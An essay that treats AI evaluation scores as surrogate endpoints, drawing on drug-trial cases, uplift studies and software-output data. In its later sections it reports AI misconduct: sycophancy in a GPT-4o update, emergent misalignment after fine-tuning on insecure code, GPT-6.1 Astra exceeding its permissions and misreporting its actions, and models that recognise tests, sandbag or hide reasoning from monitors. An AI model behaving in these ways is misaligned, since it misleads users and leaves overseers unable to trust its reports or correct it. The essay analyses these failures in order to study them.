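A model's abilities can also grow after the test. If a company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can retrain it, remove its safeguards or connect it to new tools.

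Low scores are also not evidence of safety from a harm that nobody thought to test for. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an earlier version of Anthropic's framework, in which the company said that its thresholds reflected its "current understanding of the most pressing catastrophic risks" and that it might add others.

### Do changes in a score predict changes in the outcome?

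Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, applies the statistics of surrogate endpoints to AI products. He works at Spotify, and he asks when a company can launch a change because of its score, without an A/B test. His running example is an AI assistant that answers customers' support questions. The score is the share of its replies that a second AI model, the grader, marks as correct. The outcome is the share of customers whose problem is solved without a human agent or another contact within seven days. He distinguishes four levels of validity:

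| Level | What researchers compare | The question for the support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Single replies | Does the grader agree with people about which replies are correct? |
| Cross-system | Whole models | Do people also prefer the models that score higher? |
| Unit | Users within one experiment | Among customers whose replies were equally good, does it still matter which version they used? |
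| Trial | Many changes to the product | Did the changes that raised the score most also solve the most problems? |

Companies usually check output-level and cross-system validity. Prentice's second criterion, the unit-level question, rarely applies here because the score comes from test questions and the outcome from real customers, so no single case has both a score and an outcome. A company needs trial-level evidence to launch a change because its score went up.

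Agreement with human graders doesn't provide that evidence. Even if the grader and the humans always agree about which replies are correct, a change might make more replies correct by making them longer, and customers might give up reading and phone instead. The score would accurately measure correctness but wrongly predict the effect on customers.

Unit-level validity isn't enough either. In one of Schultzberg's constructed examples, every change affects the outcome only through the score, as Prentice required. But higher-scoring outputs help users after half of the changes and put them off after the other half, so you can't tell from a rise in the score whether a change helped.

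A grader that is usually right can also get the direction of a change wrong. Suppose a change raises the share of correct replies from 63 to 65 per cent. The grader passes 90 per cent of correct replies in the old style but only 87 per cent in the new style, and it wrongly passes 5 per cent of incorrect replies in both. The score then falls by a quarter of a point, although the share of correct replies rose by two points. Testing more replies would measure this fall more precisely but would not correct the error.

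To estimate trial-level validity, a company needs a record of past changes, and noise in that record makes the relationship look weaker than it is. In Schultzberg's example, the true $R^2$ is 0.6. The changes' true effects on the score have a variance of 4, and the limited number of test questions adds 1. Their true effects on the outcome have a variance of 0.09, and the limited number of customers in each A/B test adds another 0.09. The observed figure is therefore

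$$0.6 \times \frac{4}{4+1} \times \frac{0.09}{0.09+0.09} = 0.6 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.24.$$

A company that calculated 0.24 might discard a useful score. Schultzberg can subtract the noise and recover the true relationship because each experiment reports its own margin of error, but this takes a lot of data. In simulations with 200 past changes, a true $R^2$ of 0.5 and as much noise as signal, the corrected estimate was typically off by about 0.17. The correction can also fail badly if the company ran A/B tests only on changes that had passed an earlier check. In one such case, it gives an $R^2$ of 1 when the true value is 0.6.

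Schultzberg then uses the relationship to set a rule for launching changes. Suppose the company accepts a 10 per cent chance that a change it launches does not help. In the example, it launches a change if the score rises by at least 2.9 points, drops it if the score falls by at least 3.0, and runs an A/B test otherwise. The 2.9-point threshold is a surrogate threshold effect, like the one that cancer researchers calculate for PFS. Even with an $R^2$ of 0.6, the company would launch only 14 per cent of changes and drop 6 per cent, so four in five would still need an A/B test. With an $R^2$ of 0.9, more than half would still need one.

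Schultzberg tried the method on data from Upworthy, a website that ran thousands of randomised experiments on its headlines. An AI model rated how clear each headline was about what readers would get, and he compared changes in this rating with changes in how often people clicked. For 183 headline changes, the measurements were fairly precise but the corrected $R^2$ was only 0.023. The rule would have required a rise of 134 points on a 100-point scale, so every change had to go to a live experiment.

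The Upworthy result shows that the rule is cautious when a score carries little information. The result is weak evidence against scores in general, because Schultzberg compared clarity ratings with clicks, and a vague headline can attract more clicks than a clear one.

The result also depends on which changes a company compares. Switching to a better model may raise both the score and the outcome a lot, while small edits to its instructions barely move either. A plot of all the changes would then show a strong relationship, even if the score predicts nothing among the small edits alone. Schultzberg gives an example in which $R^2$ is 0 within each of two groups of changes and 0.81 when he combines them. Knowing that much better models score higher and are more useful is therefore not enough for a decision about a small change.

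### Relying on a score removes the evidence for it

When a company launches changes based on their scores, it stops A/B testing those changes and no longer learns whether they helped. Schultzberg simulated a company that considers 150 changes in each period. Partway through, large rises in the score stopped bringing better outcomes, as might happen if developers learned to improve the score without improving the product. The company kept launching about 19 changes per period, and 31 per cent of them did not help, although the launch rule was meant to keep that share to at most 10 per cent. Changes with middling scores still went to A/B tests, but their results looked almost normal, and monitoring them revealed the problem in only 1.7 per cent of the simulations.

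He proposes running A/B tests on a random sample of the changes that the company would have launched anyway based on the score. In simulations, a company that audited 40 per cent of its launches detected the problem 96 per cent of the time, after a median of 3.5 periods. The audits don't delay a launch, since a small share of users can keep the old version for comparison. A regulator that approved every new cholesterol drug on LDL alone would need something similar, such as outcome trials for a random few, to notice when LDL stopped predicting heart attacks.

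### Other tests of scores against outcomes

Researchers at Meta have had more success. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) predicted the results of A/B tests on a chat assistant before the tests ran. They trained a model to estimate whether a user would return within six hours, and used it to score each new version's replies to the same 4,832 examples. A formula combined this score with three other facts, including whether the new version belonged to a higher or lower capability tier than the old one. They then applied the formula, unchanged, to 113 later comparisons, 68 of which showed a clear effect on users' engagement over seven days.

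| | Score alone | Combined formula |
|---|---|---|
| Definite predictions | 72 | 75 |
| Correct | 24 | 58 |
| Opposite to the real effect | 31 | 0 |

The other predictions concerned comparisons with no clear effect. Nearly all of the improvement came from the 35 comparisons between tiers, in which the score alone pointed the wrong way 31 times. Within tiers, the formula made 25 correct predictions and the score alone made 23. The formula's advantage therefore depends mostly on the tier label, and Li and colleagues haven't published the weights that would let others check it. Engagement is also a surrogate for benefit, since people may come back because the assistant helped them or because it didn't and they had to try again.

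In one medical study, AI models identified the right condition in 95 per cent of cases from a complete written description, but members of the public who used the models did so in only 34 per cent. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, attribute about half of this drop to differences that a better test could include, such as patients describing their own symptoms over several messages. The rest depends on what people do with the answers, which only behavioural studies or trials can measure. This estimate comes from a single study and may not hold elsewhere.

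Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, asked whether a score adds anything to what a company already knows. AI agents wrote tests to catch software bugs, and graders rated how well each agent had worked. An agent succeeded if its test failed on the faulty code and passed once the bug was fixed. Ratings from the four smaller graders added no clear information about success beyond the test's result on the faulty code and what it had cost. The largest grader's ratings added a little, but simple counts, such as how many files the agent had read, provided most of the same information.

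### Catastrophic harm leaves nothing to compare

If a researcher plotted the score of every AI model released so far on tasks related to biological weapons against the number of pandemics it had caused, every point would, as far as anyone knows, be at zero pandemics. Because the outcome would not vary, $R^2$ could not be calculated. The plot would look the same if the scores were unrelated to the danger, if the danger began just above the highest score so far, or if safeguards had worked.

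Nor can researchers create the missing outcomes by releasing dangerous models at random. Medicine's main safeguard, the outcome trial, is therefore unavailable.

Researchers can still try to estimate the harm from its parts. For each type of attack, Anterola and colleagues multiply

$$\text{expected harm} = \text{attempts per year} \times \text{chance of success} \times \text{harm per success},$$

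and compare the total with and without AI. Lesser incidents help with some of these numbers. Cyberattacks happen constantly, and one estimate puts their cost worldwide at about $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. But such totals are too uncertain to reveal an added catastrophe. A loss of $1 billion, one of the amounts at which California's AI safety law counts a harm as catastrophic, is 0.2 per cent of the central estimate. Ordinary incidents also reveal little about the few people who would attempt something much worse than fraud.

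The link from score to harm is still an assumption, even for cyberattacks. Anterola and colleagues base this link on how far AI agents get through a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, and they describe their numbers as illustrative. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to set a threshold.

Uplift studies help estimate the chance of success. Researchers ask some people to do a task with an AI system and others to do it without one, then compare the results. Because they can assign people at random, they can measure what the AI adds, which a benchmark can't do. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support.

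The results so far vary widely. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists several earlier studies of biological tasks. In OpenAI's 2024 trial with 100 people, GPT-4 gave at most a mild, statistically insignificant advantage over the web alone. A 2026 study of 57 novices found that AI made their answers 4.16 times as accurate. The framework's own trial covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, with 527 red teams playing attackers. Uplift was below the framework's threshold overall, but slightly above it for radiological threats.

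These studies measure different things, so their results don't form a trend. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered questions and solved problems on a computer, which doesn't show whether they could grow a virus. Laboratory studies come closer, but they have been very small. Anthropic found no evidence of uplift in one with eight people. If four of them had used the AI and four had not, even three successes with it and none without would happen by luck about one time in fourteen. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a pilot whose results were consistent with uplift, but the pilot had too few participants to measure how large the uplift was.

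Even in a large laboratory study, success on the task would be another surrogate, because volunteers who follow a protocol for a few weeks aren't determined attackers and wouldn't be allowed to finish a weapon. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a model's effect also depends on who uses it. A lone amateur may gain knowledge but still lack laboratory skill, while a state may gain less in relative terms but do far more with it. Uplift studies also can't show how many people would attempt an attack.

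### How AI scores differ from drug surrogates

Researchers measured HDL cholesterol in patients who had taken torcetrapib, so the measurement showed an effect of the drug on people. A capability score measures only what a model can do, before anyone uses it. It is closer to a laboratory measurement of how strongly torcetrapib blocks CETP, which is useful but comes a step before the surrogate. Uplift studies are closer to HDL cholesterol because they measure a change in people.

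Developers also train models to score well on tests. Pfizer chose torcetrapib partly for its effect on HDL cholesterol, but could not keep adjusting the molecule during the trial to improve that effect. AI developers can adjust a model repeatedly and check its score each time. Test questions may also end up in the training data, so a high score may partly reflect memorization. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that it is often unclear how much the test and training data overlap. Even if a score tracked usefulness before developers started trying to raise it, it may not do so afterwards.

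Outcome data can accumulate faster for ordinary uses of AI than for drugs. Li and colleagues had 489 comparisons from 27 experiments, each with results after seven days, while CETP inhibitors had only a handful of large outcome trials in two decades.

AI models change within months, and a relationship between scores and outcomes estimated from old versions applies to a new one only if the new one resembles them. Benchmarks also become less useful as scores rise. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) finds that near-ceiling scores often fail to separate models in ways that matter for their use. Harms that take years to appear, such as the loss of skills people no longer practise, may become measurable only after the company has replaced the model that caused them.

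## Which AI outcomes arise by routes a capability score does not measure?

In the documented cases, high-scoring AI systems disappointed mostly because a person had to do something with the output, and that step stayed as hard as before. In other cases the system behaved badly in a way that nobody was scoring. Fleming and DeMets devised their failure types for drugs. The types fit these cases fairly well, but some of the matches are loose.

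### Correct answers that did not help patients

The medical study in which accuracy fell from 95 to 34 per cent when members of the public used the models was a randomised trial by Bean and colleagues (2026). It also asked participants what to do next, such as caring for themselves or going to hospital. The models alone chose correctly in 56 per cent of cases, and people using them in 44 per cent. According to Raman and colleagues, people with an AI model did no better on either question than people without one, which is the comparison that resembles a drug trial.

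Raman and colleagues traced where accuracy was lost. The model was 95 per cent accurate when doctors had written a complete description of the case, 83 per cent when patients described their symptoms in a single message, and 64 per cent when patients described them over a conversation. The patients' own conclusions were less accurate still, at 34 per cent.

This resembles type B, in which the treatment improves only one of the things that decide the outcome. The match is imperfect because Fleming and DeMets drew the causal paths side by side, so improving one still helps somewhat. Here the steps come one after another. The patient has to mention the right symptoms, the model has to interpret them, and the patient has to believe the answer and act on it. A weak step can therefore undo most of the gain from a strong one.

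Part of the gap between capability scores and outcomes can appear even when the model makes the decision without a person involved. Hager and colleagues (2024) tested models that had done well on medical licensing exams using the records of real patients, and accuracy fell by up to 15 per cent. Exam questions supply all the information at once, while information about a real patient is incomplete and keeps changing.

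A trial by Abaluck and colleagues (2026) is closer to type A. Health workers used an AI assistant while deciding which patients to test for conditions such as malaria. The assistant led them to rethink their decisions, and they preferred the notes they wrote with its help, but they did not become better at giving the tests to the patients who needed them. Their good opinion of the assistant was evidently not what produces good testing decisions. (An opinion isn't a capability score, but companies often rely on users' opinions in the same way.)

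### Novices in a laboratory

Scores can also overestimate danger. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory skills that someone could misuse. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks in up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the web, and 76 to use the web without AI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that would normally block dangerous requests. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

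The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five people without it (6.6 per cent), a risk ratio of 0.79 with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial could have detected only a large effect. Even if 12 people with AI had completed the sequence, the difference would not have been statistically significant by the researchers' test.

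Other results favoured AI. Success was more common with AI in four of the five tasks, and in the task with the largest difference, 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without it (P = 0.059). In an analysis added after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4 (0.74 to 2.62). Of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by more people with AI than without it. A modest benefit therefore seems more likely than none, but the trial did not establish one.

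AI helped novices much more in tests on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, it raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, a factor of about 3.4. The study's figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, not a ratio of accuracies. AI made no difference on one of the benchmarks, a long-form virology test. The two studies had different participants, tasks and models, so the difference between their ratios can't measure how much of the benefit disappears in a laboratory.

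How long the laboratory result will hold depends on why AI helped so little. Hands-on skill may have been the obstacle, and better advice may not fix that. People in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because it shows how a task is done. It is also possible that the models of mid-2025 were not good enough. In one task they often gave wrong specifics, and participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner but asked for the right materials about as often as those without it. Newer models may make fewer such errors, so the trial is weak evidence about what newer models would add.

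The participants' impressions were unreliable. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it became more confident it would have helped.

### More code, but little more software in use

Software development gives a clearer view of where a gain stops, because each stage leaves a record. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier, since many of the people who seemed not to use AI at the time may have been using it privately. These are the estimated effects of adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised:

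| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (proposals to merge changes) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180 per cent, but releases rose by 30 per cent. Someone who judged the tools by lines of code would have expected them to transform the industry.

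Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking effect to the people who still review, merge and release the code. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of their model has a single stage, in which output depends equally on the amount of code, $x$, and the amount of human checking, $h$:

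$$\text{output} = \left(0.5\,x^{-3} + 0.5\,h^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}.$$

An elasticity of 0.25 gives the exponent of −3. Before AI, $x$ and $h$ are both 1, so output is 1. If code rises to 2.8 and checking stays the same, output rises to 1.24. With unlimited code, it rises only to 1.26. The equal weights are an assumption, so the similarity to the measured 1.3 is a coincidence, but any weights would produce a ceiling of this kind, which only a change in checking can raise.

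Releases are still a surrogate, because nobody benefits from software they don't use. Since mid-2025, new apps have increased sharply on the Apple App Store and the Chrome Web Store, increased less on Google Play, and changed little on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four, and a larger share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or people take a long time to find good ones.

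The developers chose when to adopt the tools, and may have done so just as they started a busy project. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by repeating the analysis with coding tools that don't use AI, and by confirming that the two groups had similar trends beforehand. Their data leave out software that companies write for internal use, where much of the benefit might be.

The meaning of the line count may also have changed. A developer who types 100 lines has usually thought about them, and one who accepts 1,700 lines from an agent may not have, so the same count could represent a smaller amount of valuable work. Finasteride raised a similar problem for prostate biopsies.

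### Outcomes that change while the score stays the same

A capability score describes a model, but the model's effects depend on what people connect it to, how many people use it, and who they are. All of these can change while the score stays the same.

Tools are the simplest example of such a route. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". Without those tools, the same model could do much less damage. On 29 September 2026, less than four weeks after the model's release, OpenAI added an appendix on a product called dots to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the main safety document for the model. Dots are agents that run all the time, powered by GPT-6 Astra. The model would get the same exam results inside a dot, but an agent that acts continuously has many more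 chances to do something useful or harmful.

A rare harm may never appear in testing but still affect many people once a model is widely used. If one conversation in a million leads someone to hurt themselves, a thousand testers having a hundred conversations each will probably see no case, but a hundred million conversations would produce about a hundred cases.

People can also change how they use a model. OpenAI reported in 2025 that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year before. A model that gave harmless answers about recipes could now be giving harmful ones about a marriage, while its mathematics and coding scores stayed the same.

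Developers can also reduce harm by limiting access to a model, which leaves its score unchanged. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI decided to limit the release of GPT-6 Astra because of concerns about hacking. A high hacking score is therefore a poor guide to the damage to expect unless we know who has the full version.

These cases resemble type C, in which the treatment acts by a route that bypasses the surrogate. But in Fleming and DeMets's examples the danger was that researchers would discard a good drug, whereas here the overlooked effect can be good or bad. The change also occurs in the product around the model rather than in the model that developers scored. Testing a model with its tools attached solves part of the problem, but no test before release can reproduce the number of users or what they will want a year later.

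### Harm that came with the improvement

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how the update came to be released.

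OpenAI trains a model partly by rating its responses with a set of reward signals and making highly rated kinds of response more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

Before the launch, tests on fixed sets of questions generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the positive results more weight than the testers' doubts and began the rollout on 24 April. It started to withdraw the update on 28 April.

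This is a type D failure, and it shows a limit to A/B tests. OpenAI's tests measured approval, through thumbs-up ratings, preferences between versions and patterns of use. Training had raised approval partly by making the model more agreeable, so the tests recorded a harmful change as an improvement. In the terms used for drugs, the harm was closer to on-target than off-target, because the flattery that pleased people also misled them. More precise ratings would not have helped. The comparison with drugs is loose in one respect, since OpenAI acted on the model's behaviour and did not count how many people that behaviour had hurt.

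A laboratory experiment produced something more like an off-target effect. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't tell the user. The resulting model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of open questions, while the original model almost never did. The same insecure code had no such effect when the users in the examples had asked for it for a security class, so the apparent intention behind the code seems to have mattered more than the code itself.

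Later experiments produced similar results by training models on bad medical or financial advice. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that a few hundred examples of good behaviour were enough to undo most of the damage, at least in the models they tested. The researchers in these experiments chose bad training data on purpose, so the harm was not a by-product of a developer improving a score. But the results show that training on one narrow task can change behaviour on very different tasks, which a test of the narrow task would not detect.

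In the most recent case, OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness, or stopping before a task is finished. But it was also more likely to carry on without asking permission and to use outside tools when that could be unsafe, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. In some tests it did not accurately report what it had done.

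*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that safety and alignment always involve a trade-off. An agent that pushes through obstacles finishes more work, but some obstacles are there on purpose. If the same tendency leads an agent to finish more work and to push through those obstacles, this is again an on-target harm, and a test that credits only finished tasks would reward it. OpenAI plans to investigate the cause, so this explanation could turn out to be wrong.

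During 2026, several AI companies also disclosed that agents had gone beyond their instructions and broken into outside systems, in some cases during testing.

### Developers test behaviour as well as ability

A defender of the developers can reasonably object that nobody relies on capability scores alone. Companies also test propensities, and GPT-6.1 Astra shows that these tests can stop a release. At the time of the GPT-4o episode, the tests that could block an OpenAI launch were mostly about malicious users, and the company used its tests of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block launches. OpenAI learned from the episode. It promised to treat such behaviour as a reason not to launch, and it added a test for sycophancy.

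OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra much more extensively than earlier models. The model had to pass a new set of alignment tests, which measure whether a model does what people intend, before it could be used even inside the company. OpenAI also tested it in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

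These tests weaken the analogy with a single surrogate. A developer that measures ability, honesty and respect for limits is more like a drug company that measures cholesterol, blood pressure and aldosterone. Such a company would have had a much better chance of stopping torcetrapib in time.

But a panel of tests covers only the routes that someone has thought of. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while and had researchers working on related problems, yet it had no test for sycophancy when it released the update. The test it has since added protects against a repeat, as measuring aldosterone does for new CETP inhibitors, but offers little protection against new kinds of failure. Combining changes adds a further difficulty, since testing each change to GPT-4o separately had found nothing wrong.

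Tests of the same propensity can also disagree. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other organisations rely on) in simulations. OpenAI had described the model as better at staying within its authorised scope. Both findings could be right if the model oversteps less often in ordinary coding but more often when its task is to hack. The average over 54,000 coding tasks would then be a poor guide to its behaviour in hacking tasks, which are rarer and more dangerous.

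### When the model recognises a test

An AI model can sometimes detect that it is being tested, and may then behave differently. This problem has no close counterpart in Fleming and DeMets's scheme, because a drug cannot detect that it is in a trial.

Suppose a model misbehaves in some share of real situations, but behaves well whenever it recognises a test. Then

$$\text{rate in tests} = \text{rate in real use} \times (1 - \text{share of tests recognised}).$$

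In an invented example, two models behave well whenever they recognise a test. The old model misbehaves in 2 per cent of real cases and recognises one test in five, so testers see it misbehave in 1.6 per cent of tests. The new model misbehaves in 3 per cent of real cases and recognises three tests in four, so testers see it misbehave in 0.75 per cent. The measured rate falls by more than half even though the real rate rises by half.

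Nobody knows whether anything like this happened with GPT-6 Astra. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that the model recognised tests more often. Transformer reports that Apollo therefore considered the little misbehaviour it saw weak evidence about whether the model is aligned. Recognising tests doesn't show that the model is misaligned either, because a model that notices a test may behave as it would have anyway.

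It is also hard to measure whether a model recognises a test. OpenAI looks for recognition in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. It counts cases in which the model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it, and also the subset in which the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the test. The count misses cases in which the model recognises a test but doesn't write that down. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra can control its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol could, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. If the flags in the coding simulation depended on the written reasoning, some of the fall in flags could come from these changes in the chain of thought rather than from better behaviour.

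For one test, OpenAI took some of the hardest problems in ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which a "flag" is the proof that a model has solved a problem. It planted a second flag as bait in the software that runs the test. A model that takes the bait has left its assigned task, but one that ignores it may be respecting the limits or may have recognised the trap. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a misaligned model could pass many of the published tests. OpenAI conceded part of this six days after the release, when it added to the system card that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

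A low score on a dangerous task is reassuring only if the model was trying. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform deliberately, its monitors did not catch it. OpenAI wrote in the system card, quoted by Transformer, that if the model did this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". OpenAI had pushed the model to evade its monitors in these tests, so they show an ability and not a tendency. OpenAI has also seen no evidence that the model hides messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning. Still, using a low score to rule out a harm assumes that the model made an honest effort, which is itself a propensity.

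More realistic tests would help. The 54,000 tasks came from OpenAI's own use, so they were probably harder to tell from real work than a staged temptation. Watching real use avoids the problem more directly. OpenAI now monitors every outside use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, and in 2025 it noticed the sycophancy within two days of completing the rollout. But the monitors, which read the chain of thought among other things, look for misbehaviour by the model, so they would not detect a patient who drew the wrong conclusion from a correct answer.
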